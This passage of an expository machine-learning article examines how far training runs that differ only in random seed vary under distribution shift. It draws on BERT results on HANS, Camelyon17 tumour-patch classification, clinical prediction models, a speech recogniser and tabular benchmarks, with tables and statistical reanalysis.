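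The other reading is that the covariance reflects a property of the run. Unrelated errors would average out over 1,000 pairs, leaving the runs with similar scores. The scores stay far apart only because a run tends to treat all the swaps in a similar way.

Runs that handle swaps well tend to handle prepositions, relative clauses and conjunctions well too. Scores on the category's five templates have standard deviations of 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. The average of the five scores would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points if they were uncorrelated and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The observed value is 12, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.8 between templates. Repetition within each template cannot explain this correlation, so something more general must affect the scores, presumably how much each run relies on word overlap. But all the templates share a small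 vocabulary and a simple style, so the correlation doesn't show that the same runs would do better on natural text.

Individual runs also don't follow one rule without exception. If every run got either all the swaps right or all of them wrong, an average accuracy of 19% would imply a standard deviation of 39 points, more than twice the observed figure. Even the best run got a third of the swaps wrong. Runs seem to differ in how strongly word order affects their answers, and none has mastered syntax, since all 100 fail on at least 96% of the passives. These failures also make it less likely that the better runs simply have a general bias towards "non-entailment", which would probably have raised their scores on passives too.

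McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different minima that fit MNLI equally well, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 networks supports this. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* that the runs that generalise and those that follow the overlap rule lie in separate basins of the loss.

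### Changing the pretraining seed

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained copy of BERT, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that runs would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated. The 25 copies of BERT released with *The MultiBERTs* can be used to test this. A team at Google pretrained each copy with different initial weights and a different data order, then fine-tuned each one five times on MNLI.

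The table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

| Test | Same pretrained copy | Different pretrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment pairs | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs varied over a range of nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. *The MultiBERTs* describes the effect of that seed as much more pronounced on data unlike the training set. This is true in percentage points, since changing the pretraining seed lowers agreement by 6.4 points on the HANS pairs and by 3.5 on MNLI. In relative terms, however, disagreement rises by about 55% on both, from 11.7% to 18.1% on the HANS pairs and from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI. The increase in points is larger on HANS because disagreement was already higher there.

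The same team separated the two sources of variation more directly in a study of gender bias. They used each of the 25 copies to train five systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to, then measured how closely the systems' choices correlated with the actual gender balance of occupations. Accuracy was stable, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The average correlation for each copy's five systems had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for randomly chosen groups of five, so most of the variance between copies came from pretraining. However, these systems kept BERT's own weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, so the later training had less opportunity to change the outcome than it has on HANS.

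### Larger and newer models

In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, larger models scored better on HANS but did not vary noticeably less.

| Model family | Smaller version, mean (SD) | Larger version, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.3 (1.5) | 72.4 (1.8) |
| XLNet | 66.3 (1.1) | 75.8 (1.2) |
| RoBERTa | 72.5 (1.0) | 75.9 (1.0) |

With ten runs per model, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed.

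In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models on MNLI. They searched for shortcuts that the classifier relied on, then retrained its last layer on data in which those shortcuts no longer predicted the label. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. Zhou and colleagues found standard deviations of only 1.0 to 1.5 points between runs of the same two models, so a gain that large is unlikely to come from the seed alone. The gain does not show whether the retrained models vary less from run to run.

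*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reuses the settings of the 100-run experiment and reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes, instead of three, significantly improves accuracy on HANS. The low average in the 100-run experiment is thus partly due to stopping after three passes. It would take many seeds to establish whether the extra passes also reduce the variation between runs, as longer training did for Jordan's image classifiers.

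For larger models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MNLI, then trained it further on either more MNLI pairs or pairs written by another copy of the model. When they started from the model trained on all of MNLI, accuracy on HANS fell sizeably but unevenly as they added data, a result they call inconclusive. Without repeated seeds, the unevenness could come from the added data or from chance in training. *The Heuristic Core* (2024), which examines how BERT-sized models come to succeed on HANS, acknowledges that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise differently.

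People now usually give large models a written prompt instead of fine-tuning them for each task. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 scored 96.7% and 100% on the two parts of a lexical overlap test, but 95.8% and 73.5% on the two parts of a subsequence test. The much smaller Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) scored 52.3% on HANS, barely above guessing, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

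These scores can't be used to measure how much training runs vary, because each comes from a single set of weights. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tests models with up to 235 billion parameters and averages three repetitions of each experiment, but it repeats the prompting without retraining the models. GPT-4's near-perfect results suggest that seeds may no longer matter much for lexical overlap in the strongest models. However, GPT-4 scored 73.5% on one part of the subsequence test, so another training run could score quite differently there.

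## Tumour detection in a new hospital: Camelyon17

Researchers generated HANS from templates, which partly explains why runs differ so much on it. Camelyon17 consists of real medical images, and any hospital that uses software trained elsewhere faces this kind of shift. Runs of the same pipeline also differ by many points on Camelyon17.

### Patches, slides and hospitals

Breast cancer often spreads to nearby lymph nodes. To check for this, pathologists cut a thin section of a node, stain it with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, and examine it under a microscope or as a digital scan. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of ten benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a classification task built from 50 such scans from five Dutch hospitals. The task is to classify patches of 96 by 96 pixels cut from the scans. A patch is positive if pathologists marked any tumour in its central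 32 by 32 pixels. Half the patches in each part of the dataset are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Part | Source | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three hospitals | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Shifted validation | A fourth hospital | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth hospital | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Earlier research had found that staining was the main source of variation between hospitals in such data. The scanners also differ. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024) report in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* that three of the five hospitals used the same scanner and the other two each used a different one. Those three are the training hospitals, so all the training images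 come from one scanner and the test images come from another.

In-distribution accuracy is a narrower measure than usual here, because the validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Adjacent patches are 32 pixels apart, so they share two thirds of their pixels. About one patch in ten went into the validation set, and many of these overlap with training patches. A network can therefore score very well in-distribution without being able to detect tumours in a new patient, even at a hospital in the training data.

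Miller and colleagues saw an effect of this kind of overlap in an early version of the wildlife-camera benchmark. It divided photographs at random between training and in-distribution testing. Because the cameras take photographs in bursts, nearly identical images ended up in both sets. The fine-tuned models all had high in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy at new locations varied widely, so plotting the second against the first gave a nearly vertical line. When the benchmark's designers divided the photographs by date instead, the linear trend was much clearer.

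### Ten runs of one pipeline

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, from scratch with ten seeds instead of their usual three per benchmark, because the results varied so much. They chose the settings and when to stop training in two ways, using patches from either the training hospitals or the fourth hospital. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

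| Data used to choose settings and stopping point | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| Fourth hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |

The 6.4-point spread is the benchmark's headline figure, but the same runs also had a 5.2-point spread in-distribution. Some may have stopped before they had fully learned the training hospitals' data. The first row is better evidence of underspecification because its ten runs were almost equally accurate in-distribution but had a standard deviation of 4.9 points at the test hospital. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 15 points apart.

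In-distribution accuracies are close to 100%, which leaves them little room to vary and exaggerates the contrast. But on the probit scale, the standard deviation is still roughly four times as large at the test hospital as in-distribution (about 0.13 compared with 0.03).

This is unusual among the WILDS benchmarks. When Koh and colleagues used in-distribution data to choose settings for the wildlife photographs, satellite images, product reviews and computer code, the standard deviation under shift was between 0.1 and 0.8 points on each benchmark's own measure. They found that performance on most of the benchmarks varied about as much in-distribution as under shift, and suggested that training on several domains and selecting models on shifted data may have reduced underspecification. For Camelyon17, however, the in-distribution and shifted spreads look similar only in the second row of the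 table, where the stopping rule also made in-distribution accuracy vary.

Three training methods designed for distribution shift, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, did not help. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the average and covariance of the network's internal features. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between hospitals. Group DRO concentrates on the hospital with the highest loss. Their average accuracies at the test hospital were 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. Their standard deviations were between 7.3 and 8.1 points, slightly above the 6.4 for ordinary training.

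Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the test patches are not inherently too hard for the network. The runs showed no sign of becoming more alike. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs rose from 6.3 to 9.8 points, although with only ten runs in each group an increase of that size could easily be chance.

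The baseline still gives similar results. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a single training run of the same type of network reached 96.6% accuracy in distribution but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

### How much ten slides can show

If errors on different patches were independent, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs on the 85,054 patches would be at most √(0.25/85,054), or 0.17 percentage points. The observed 4.9 points is almost 30 times as large, so independent errors account for only about a thousandth of the variance. The rest comes from covariance between errors on different patches, which makes the runs' scores vary as much as they would on a test of fewer than a hundred patches with independent errors.

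These differences are real on the ten test slides but might not persist on other slides from the same hospital. The 85,054 patches may provide little information about the hospital as a whole, as the design effect shows. Koh and colleagues don't report the intra-cluster correlation ρ, so the table uses a range of values. It assumes that each slide has about 8,500 patches and that the run has 70% accuracy.

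| Correlation within slides, ρ | Effective number of patches | Standard deviation of the score over new sets of ten slides, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85,054 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 989 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.5 |

If ρ were only 0.1, a single run's score would vary between sets of ten slides about as much as different runs' scores vary on the existing set. Slides with larger tumours also contribute more patches, which reduces the effective sample size further.

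The table gives the uncertainty in one run's score, not in the difference between two runs, where any difficulty shared by all runs cancels out. The order of the runs would change on new slides only if different runs are more accurate on different slides. For this alone to explain the 4.9-point spread, each run's accuracy would have to vary independently from slide to slide with a standard deviation of 4.9 × √10, or about 15 points. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that some runs handle the hospital's staining and scanner better, which affect all ten slides. Each run's accuracy on each slide would show which explanation is right.

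Clustering also can't produce a spread by itself. It magnifies a difference between runs by repeating it over thousands of patches, but the runs must already differ in some relevant way. The in-distribution validation patches are clustered too, since they come from 30 slides, yet the runs' scores on them had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

### Averaging over seeds

Because runs of one pipeline differ this much, seeds might explain why Camelyon17 does not show the linear trend. To test this, Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on the dataset, including many types of neural network and some simpler classifiers. These are the models whose accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50% to 95% when their in-distribution accuracy was 95%. The linear fit had an R² of 0.40. They then trained each model ten times with different seeds and plotted the averages. If seeds caused the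 scatter, averaging should have brought the points close to a line, but R² was 0.39.

A simple calculation shows how much improvement to expect. Let S be the variance that the line explains. Let U be the variance around the line due to lasting differences between configurations, such as the choice of architecture, and E the variance due to seeds. Averaging ten runs divides E by ten and leaves U unchanged:

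R² for single runs = S / (S + U + E)

R² for averages of ten = S / (S + U + E/10).

This assumes that seeds scatter the points independently around a fixed line and that averaging doesn't change S. The table's last column gives the R² that averaging would produce if seeds caused all the scatter (U = 0).

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten | R² expected if seeds caused all the scatter |
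|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| With targeted colour augmentation | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

For models trained from scratch, the result is far from 0.87, so most of the scatter must come from differences between configurations. The ten WILDS runs show that seeds also contribute, even though averaging lowered R² from 0.40 to 0.39. Their effect can be substantial in percentage points and still be small next to the 45-point range between models. If seeds caused a fifth of the scatter, for example, averaging would raise R² only to 0.45. The measured value could be lower than that because the number of models is limited, or because the averages also vary less in in-distribution accuracy.

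This result supports the conclusion that seed noise alone does not break the linear trend. It also means that two architectures with the same in-distribution accuracy can differ consistently across seeds at the test hospital. However, every model was tested on the same ten slides. If an architecture happened to suit those slides, averaging over seeds would not remove its advantage, so some of U may be specific to them.

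Pretraining on ImageNet didn't restore the trend. According to the formulas, seeds account for about three quarters of the scatter among pretrained models, but this estimate is fragile because R² is so close to zero. If the single-run value had been 0.10 instead of 0.05, the estimated share would be about a third. Either way, the averages show almost no trend, so substantial differences between configurations remain. R² can also be low when all the models have similar in-distribution accuracy, which leaves little variation for a line to explain.

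Miller and colleagues also trained with colour augmentation, randomly altering the colours of the training patches to imitate the visual differences between hospitals. Average accuracy at the test hospital rose considerably, and R² for single runs rose to 0.77. Large fluctuations remained, but averaging removed most of them and raised R² to 0.95. By the formulas, seeds now caused about nine tenths of the scatter around the trend, so the configurations largely agree once training covers a wider range of colours.

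Miller and colleagues say it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same line, because all the models trained with augmentation had fairly high in-distribution accuracy.

The trend also depends on which hospital is held out. In their work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 944 models and tested them on two held-out hospitals, with 129,838 and 146,722 patches. At both, shifted accuracy had a strong positive correlation with in-distribution accuracy. The patch counts don't match those of the WILDS test hospital (85,054) or validation hospital (34,904), so these must be two of the three WILDS training hospitals, which all share a scanner. If the third was used for training here, the training data included images from that scanner. Even so, by searching for unfavourable subsets, they found 35,000 patches at one hospital and 60,000 at the other on which the correlation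 was negative.

### Near-duplicate test images

Miller and colleagues suspected that clustered patches might also contribute to the scatter. They tested this in a simulation with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, its rebuilt test set, using only the airplane and cat classes. From each set they took k images per class, then made altered copies until they had 10,000 test images. When k is small, the test sets look large but contain very few distinct photographs.

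When k was one or two, the models' accuracies on the two sets were only loosely related. As k grew to 100 and then 500, the scatter shrank substantially, with R² rising from 0.66 with few originals to 0.94 with many. All the models had trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the change came entirely from the test data.

They also did the reverse, building 50,000 training images from a few originals and leaving the test sets unchanged. This weakened the trend much less than reducing the variety of the test sets did. Even with two originals per class, R² was 0.89.

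The simulation shows that near-duplicates can hide a linear trend, but it probably overstates their effect in Camelyon17. Altered copies of one photograph all show the same object, whereas a slide of roughly 10,000 by 20,000 pixels contains many different areas of tissue. The simulation also reduced the variety of both test sets, while Camelyon17's in-distribution patches come from 30 slides.

The colour-augmentation result is evidence that clustering alone is not a sufficient explanation. Those models were tested on the same ten slides, with the same overlapping patches, and their results still came close to a line after averaging. Clustering and colour more likely act together. If the new hospital's colours cause a model to make a mistake, it repeats that mistake on thousands of related patches. The repetition does little harm when the colours don't cause mistakes.

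### Accuracy that falls as training continues

Teney and colleagues took the ten networks from the WILDS baseline and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. The new seeds made little difference. For nearly all ten networks, in-distribution accuracy tended to rise and accuracy at the test hospital tended to fall with more passes. Pooling the networks and keeping only the final pass hid this trade-off, because accuracy at the test hospital varied so much between networks that the plotted points formed a vertical line instead of a falling one.

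This makes the models that scored 95% at both the training hospitals and the test hospital harder to interpret. Because high accuracy at both is possible, the wide range of test-hospital accuracy among models at that level is underspecification. But the WILDS runs reached 98.7% in-distribution, and the last few points may depend on cues that do not carry over to the test hospital, which would be a structural failure.

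### Stain augmentation

Newer forms of colour augmentation raise average accuracy at the test hospital much further, but most leave large differences between runs. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, compared ten training methods on the WILDS split, using a DenseNet-121 and five seeds for each. The table shows six of these methods. Its last column gives the approximate standard deviation on the probit scale.

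| Method | Average accuracy, % | Standard deviation, in points | Standard deviation, probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 | 11.3 | 0.30 |
| Conversion of all images to one reference colouring | 78.0 | 14.7 | 0.50 |
| Mild random stain changes | 80.4 | 6.6 | 0.24 |
| Random stain templates | 85.2 | 6.7 | 0.29 |
| Strong random stain changes | 88.4 | 7.3 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial stain changes (Hong's method) | 93.9 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

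Hong describes these accuracies as slide-level, but the WILDS figures are averages over patches, so the two may not be directly comparable.

Random stain changes raised average accuracy by 16 to 25 points. The standard deviation fell from 11.3 to about 7 points, but that fall is not reliable, because a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third and there was no consistent fall on the probit scale. A hospital that trained one network with strong random stain changes could expect an average error rate of about 12%, but with a standard deviation of 7 points it might easily get 5% or 20%.

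Hong's own method did narrow the spread. It starts from a physical model of a stained slide, in which the light that reaches each pixel j is

Iⱼ = I₀ exp(−W hⱼ).

Here I₀ is the incoming light, W contains the colours of the two stains, and hⱼ gives the amount of each stain at that pixel. At every training step, the method searches within a fixed range for the change in stain colour and amount that most increases the network's loss, then trains on the altered image. This range comes from measurements of 1,000 training images and allows the stain colours to rotate by up to 20 degrees in colour space.

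Even with five runs per method, chance would seldom produce a difference as large as that between 1.6 points and about 7. The difference may arise because each run has its own weaknesses. In the random network that D'Amour and colleagues analysed, each seed was vulnerable to small shifts in a different direction. Random colour changes may seldom hit a run's weakest direction, whereas the adversarial method searches for that direction in each run and trains the network to resist it.

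Searching for harmful changes seems to work only if the changes resemble real differences in staining. AdvST, an adversarial method that alters general properties such as contrast and sharpness, averaged 56.4%, below ordinary training. Another variant used the same stain model but searched for changes that lowered the loss, and averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

Hong also claims to guarantee that each stain measurement from a new hospital will fall within the permitted range with at least 95% confidence. The inequality used for this guarantee requires independent samples from the same distribution as the new images, but the 1,000 images come from a few hospitals with one scanner, and a new hospital is a different source. The experimental result doesn't depend on the guarantee, but it comes from one test hospital with ten slides, so it doesn't show that the spread would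 be equally small elsewhere.

Experiments with other combinations of hospitals show a similar pattern. Tomar and colleagues trained on one hospital at a time and tested on the other four, with ten runs for each training hospital. They used larger patches and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and split the data by patient so that validation patients were new to the network. Adding random colour changes and blur raised average accuracy at the unseen hospitals from 62.4% to 85.5%. The average standard deviation fell from 2.7 to 1.8 points, but on the probit scale it stayed at about 0.07 to 0.08.

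These spreads are smaller than on the WILDS split, even without colour augmentation. One likely reason is that each score covers four hospitals, so a run's poor result at one is partly offset by its results at the others. The choice of training hospital mattered far more than the seed. With colour changes and blur, networks trained on one hospital's data averaged 93.1% at the others, while those trained on another's averaged only 74.8%.

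Tomar and colleagues also trained networks to rely on cell nuclei, whose shape and arrangement vary less between hospitals than their colour does. During training, each network saw the original image and a black-and-white outline of its nuclei, and a penalty pushed its representations of the two to be similar. Combining this with colour changes and blur raised the average accuracy to 91.8% and lowered the standard deviation to 0.9 points. On the probit scale, that standard deviation is about 0.06, a modest improvement on augmentation alone.

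### Pathology foundation models

Another way to raise accuracy is to start from a pathology foundation model, a network pretrained on a large collection of tissue images, usually without labels. In 2023 results listed on Wizwand's leaderboard *Tile-level classification on WILDS (test)*, Phikon scored 97.1%, Virchow 97.0% and CTransPath 94.7%, well above the original baseline of roughly 70%. PLIP scored 86.9%, about the same as a small network with random stain augmentation, so pathology pretraining does not guarantee a high score.

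Wizwand gives one score per model and no spread between seeds. But a high average limits how far apart runs can be in percentage points. At 97% accuracy, a standard deviation of 0.3 on the probit scale, like that of ordinary training in Hong's experiment, would be only about 2 points. The runs' accuracies would be much closer together even if their sensitivity to the shift varied as much as before. Two points would still matter in practice, since the average error rate would be only 3%.

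Researchers rarely repeat the pretraining itself because of its cost. *Nanopath* (2026) repeated it for small pathology foundation models, pretraining each of two versions with three seeds and keeping the later tests fixed. The overall score averaged 0.619 for one version, with a standard deviation of 0.0023 across seeds, and 0.646 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.0004.

That is very little variation, but the overall score combines several tests, so gains on one can offset losses on another. Ten untrained networks with random weights also had nearly equal overall scores, with a mean of 0.473 and a standard deviation of 0.0028. Because even networks that have learned nothing about tissue can have steady overall scores, this steadiness is weak evidence that two pretraining runs would perform similarly at a particular hospital.

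## Clinical models, speech recognition and tabular data

HANS and Camelyon17 are extreme cases, so they don't show how common large differences between runs are. Across other clinical models, a speech recogniser, and models of survey and administrative records, the differences between runs under shift range from almost none to large.

### Retinal photographs, skin conditions and kidney injury

D'Amour and colleagues retrained three medical systems. The first detects eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies on photographs from four types of camera. The copies differed only in the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The shifted test used photographs from a fifth type of camera. The ten AUROC scores varied more on these 287 photographs than on the 3,712 in the ordinary test set (one-sided p = 0.007).

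D'Amour and colleagues ran this significance test to rule out the smaller sample as the cause, but the test compares observed standard deviations, which include test-set noise. If the two sets were equally hard, noise alone would make the standard deviation on the 287 photographs about 3.6 times as large as on the larger set. Two of the ten runs provide better evidence, because their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but one run's matched much better than the other's on the fifth.

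The second system identifies skin conditions from photographs. It was also trained ten times, and the stress test measured accuracy within each skin type, on a standard scale from light to dark. To see how much of the variation between runs was noise, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and recalculated the spread for random groups of the same sizes. The real spread was not unusual for types II, III and V (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42). It was unusual only for type IV, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

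The third system uses the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which hospitals usually measure in a routine morning panel. A test later in the day often means the patient needs closer monitoring. Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, but its rate among creatinine samples is 6% between midnight and 6 a.m. and 9% in the evening. A model can therefore use the hour as a cue, which may fail at a hospital that schedules its tests differently.

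D'Amour and colleagues trained three types of recurrent network (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM) with five seeds each. They then moved the test records to other times of day, and in a second version also removed all blood tests outside a basic panel. Scores, measured as normalised area under the precision–recall curve, ranged from about 32 to 38. A high score means a model finds many true cases with few false alarms. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst runs, averaged over the day's four six-hour periods.

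| Test data | All 15 runs | SRU | UGRNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.18 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Times changed | 1.48 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Times changed, fewer blood tests | 1.78 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Scores from the 15 runs are more widely dispersed on altered data, as D'Amour and colleagues report, but the gaps widen by only fractions of a point. Much of the spread comes from the type of network, and the seed has only a small effect.

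Decisions about individual patients varied more. When early-morning measurements moved to the afternoon and the extra blood tests disappeared, one LSTM run raised 394 new alarms and another raised 764, with only 103 in common. Some mismatch is expected, since two runs have different borderline patients even if they rely on the same cues. It is harder to explain the near doubling in new alarms this way, which suggests that the second run relied more on the hour or the pattern of tests.

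Removing the time of day from the training data neither lowered the score nor removed the cue. A small classifier could still recover the hour from the network's internal features with 85% accuracy. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that, in clinical risk models more generally, retraining can substantially change a patient's predicted risk even when overall scores stay similar. These changes are often larger in high-capacity models.

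### Recent studies at more than one site

Some studies measure variation between seeds only on in-distribution data. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points across three seeds on its internal test, but its external results come from one seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a formula for the probability that one medical imaging model's claimed superiority over another is false.

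In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small image network four times, using different random seeds, on 2,930 retinal photographs from the APTOS collection. They tested each run on 366 other APTOS photographs and 1,744 from another collection, Messidor-2. They scored the runs by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors most. The mean kappa was 0.882 on APTOS (standard deviation 0.009) and 0.410 on Messidor-2 (standard deviation 0.057). The run with the highest score on Messidor-2 had the lowest score on APTOS.

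Noise is unlikely to explain the wider spread. The 95% interval for one run on Messidor-2 implies a standard error of about 0.027, half the standard deviation between runs. The noise in the differences between runs should be even smaller, because all four were tested on the same photographs.

However, all four runs missed most of the Messidor-2 cases that needed referral. They caught only 16% to 35%, whereas the main run caught 93% on APTOS. The main run's best threshold for referral fell from a predicted probability of 0.187 on APTOS to 0.007 on Messidor-2. When most probabilities are far too low, a small difference in how low they are can change many grades. Part of the spread between runs may therefore come from differences in calibration rather than in which signs of disease they recognise.

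The effect is milder in *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, which trained a network with five seeds to outline polyps in colonoscopy images. The Dice score measures overlap with the reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.005 to 0.006 on two familiar collections and 0.014 to 0.020 on two new ones. The new collections contain more images than the familiar ones, so small samples did not cause the larger variation.

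Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, outlined brain tumours in scans from Spain and Nigeria. The seed affected the outline of the tumour core much more than that of the whole tumour. For the core in the Nigerian scans, they could not determine which of two competing systems was better with any of the detector seeds they tried.

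*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) found that the spread across seeds did not widen under shift. It fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about liver scans, using four methods and three seeds for each. Average accuracy fell from about 64% on the internal test to 48% on the external one, but the standard deviation across seeds averaged 0.67 points on the internal test and 0.65 on the external one. Three seeds per method could miss a modest increase, though probably not one as large as the sixfold increase in retinal grading. A severe shift can evidently lower the accuracy of every run by about the same amount.

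### Six seeds of a speech recogniser

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much larger contrast in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted Granite-Speech-2B, which connects an audio encoder to a language model with two billion parameters, by training only the connecting module and a small set of weights added inside the language model. Every run started from the same released values for these weights, so the seed could affect training only through data order and dropout. Each run made one pass through 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

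Word error rate is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Across six seeds, it varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, which would happen one time in six if the two rankings were unrelated. This result is a reason not to choose runs by in-distribution error, but it doesn't show that low in-distribution error raises error under distribution shift.

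Scores also vary more on harder recordings. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on the easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on its harder test set and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains some of the increase in variation, but Ginjala and colleagues attribute most of it to the shift.

The researchers checked for test-set noise by enlarging the accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances. They measured the ratio of the error rate for the worst-served accent to that for the best-served. The evaluation interval for this ratio, calculated by resampling utterances, became nine times narrower, partly because the smallest accent group grew from 51 utterances to 1,500. But the ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. Resampling whole speakers instead of utterances made little difference, so the clustering of utterances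 by speaker does not explain the spread.

This ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with overall word error rate, and adjusting for overall error left only 4% of its variance between seeds. The check is good evidence that some seeds produce worse recognisers for Common Voice, but weak evidence that they treat accents differently beyond this difference in overall error.

The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger on Fair-Speech, which has ethnicity labels. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the evaluation interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues measured the gap between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups as a share of the overall error rate. After the same adjustment, 81% of this gap's variance between seeds remained. They also varied how strongly the connecting module compressed the audio. In a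 balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression explained 8%. For the gaps between age groups and between men and women, compression explained about 90% and the seed less than 10%.

Dropout was a minor cause of the variation between seeds. Without it, the standard deviation across four seeds was still 78% as large for the ethnicity gap and at least 92% as large on three other measures. The order of the data is the most likely source of the remaining variation, although small differences in the order of GPU calculations may also have contributed.

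More training of the same kind increased the spread across seeds. Three passes through the data instead of one multiplied the standard deviation by 1.20 for the ethnicity gap and 1.68 for accents, with no change in in-distribution error. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings multiplied the spread by 1.37.

With 460 hours of LibriSpeech recordings, the seed produced more variation than compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures. Adding 500 hours of more difficult recordings, for a total of 960, reduced this to 6. The added recordings made the training set both larger and more varied. Variety is the more plausible reason for the drop, since extra clean data had widened the spread, but an experiment that separated the two by fixing the number of utterances was inconclusive.

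These results cover only English, one family of models and the adaptation of an existing recogniser. A standard deviation from six seeds is uncertain by about a third. Results from three seeds of an eight-billion-parameter version spanned 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs normally span about two thirds as much as six, so the larger model may vary less, but there are too few runs to be sure.

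### Small differences on tabular data

Many practical models use tables with a row for each person or institution and a column for each recorded fact. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks using such tables. On three of the tasks, they ran five methods with three seeds each and concluded that variation was minimal.

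The tasks were to predict low completion rates at types of college missing from the training data, who receives food stamps in a new region, and high blood pressure in a different weight category. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM combine many small decision trees, and the other two methods are neural networks. Each entry gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of three seeds, first in-distribution and then under shift.

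| Method | Colleges | Food stamps | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| LightGBM | 0.4 / 1.7 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 0.8 |
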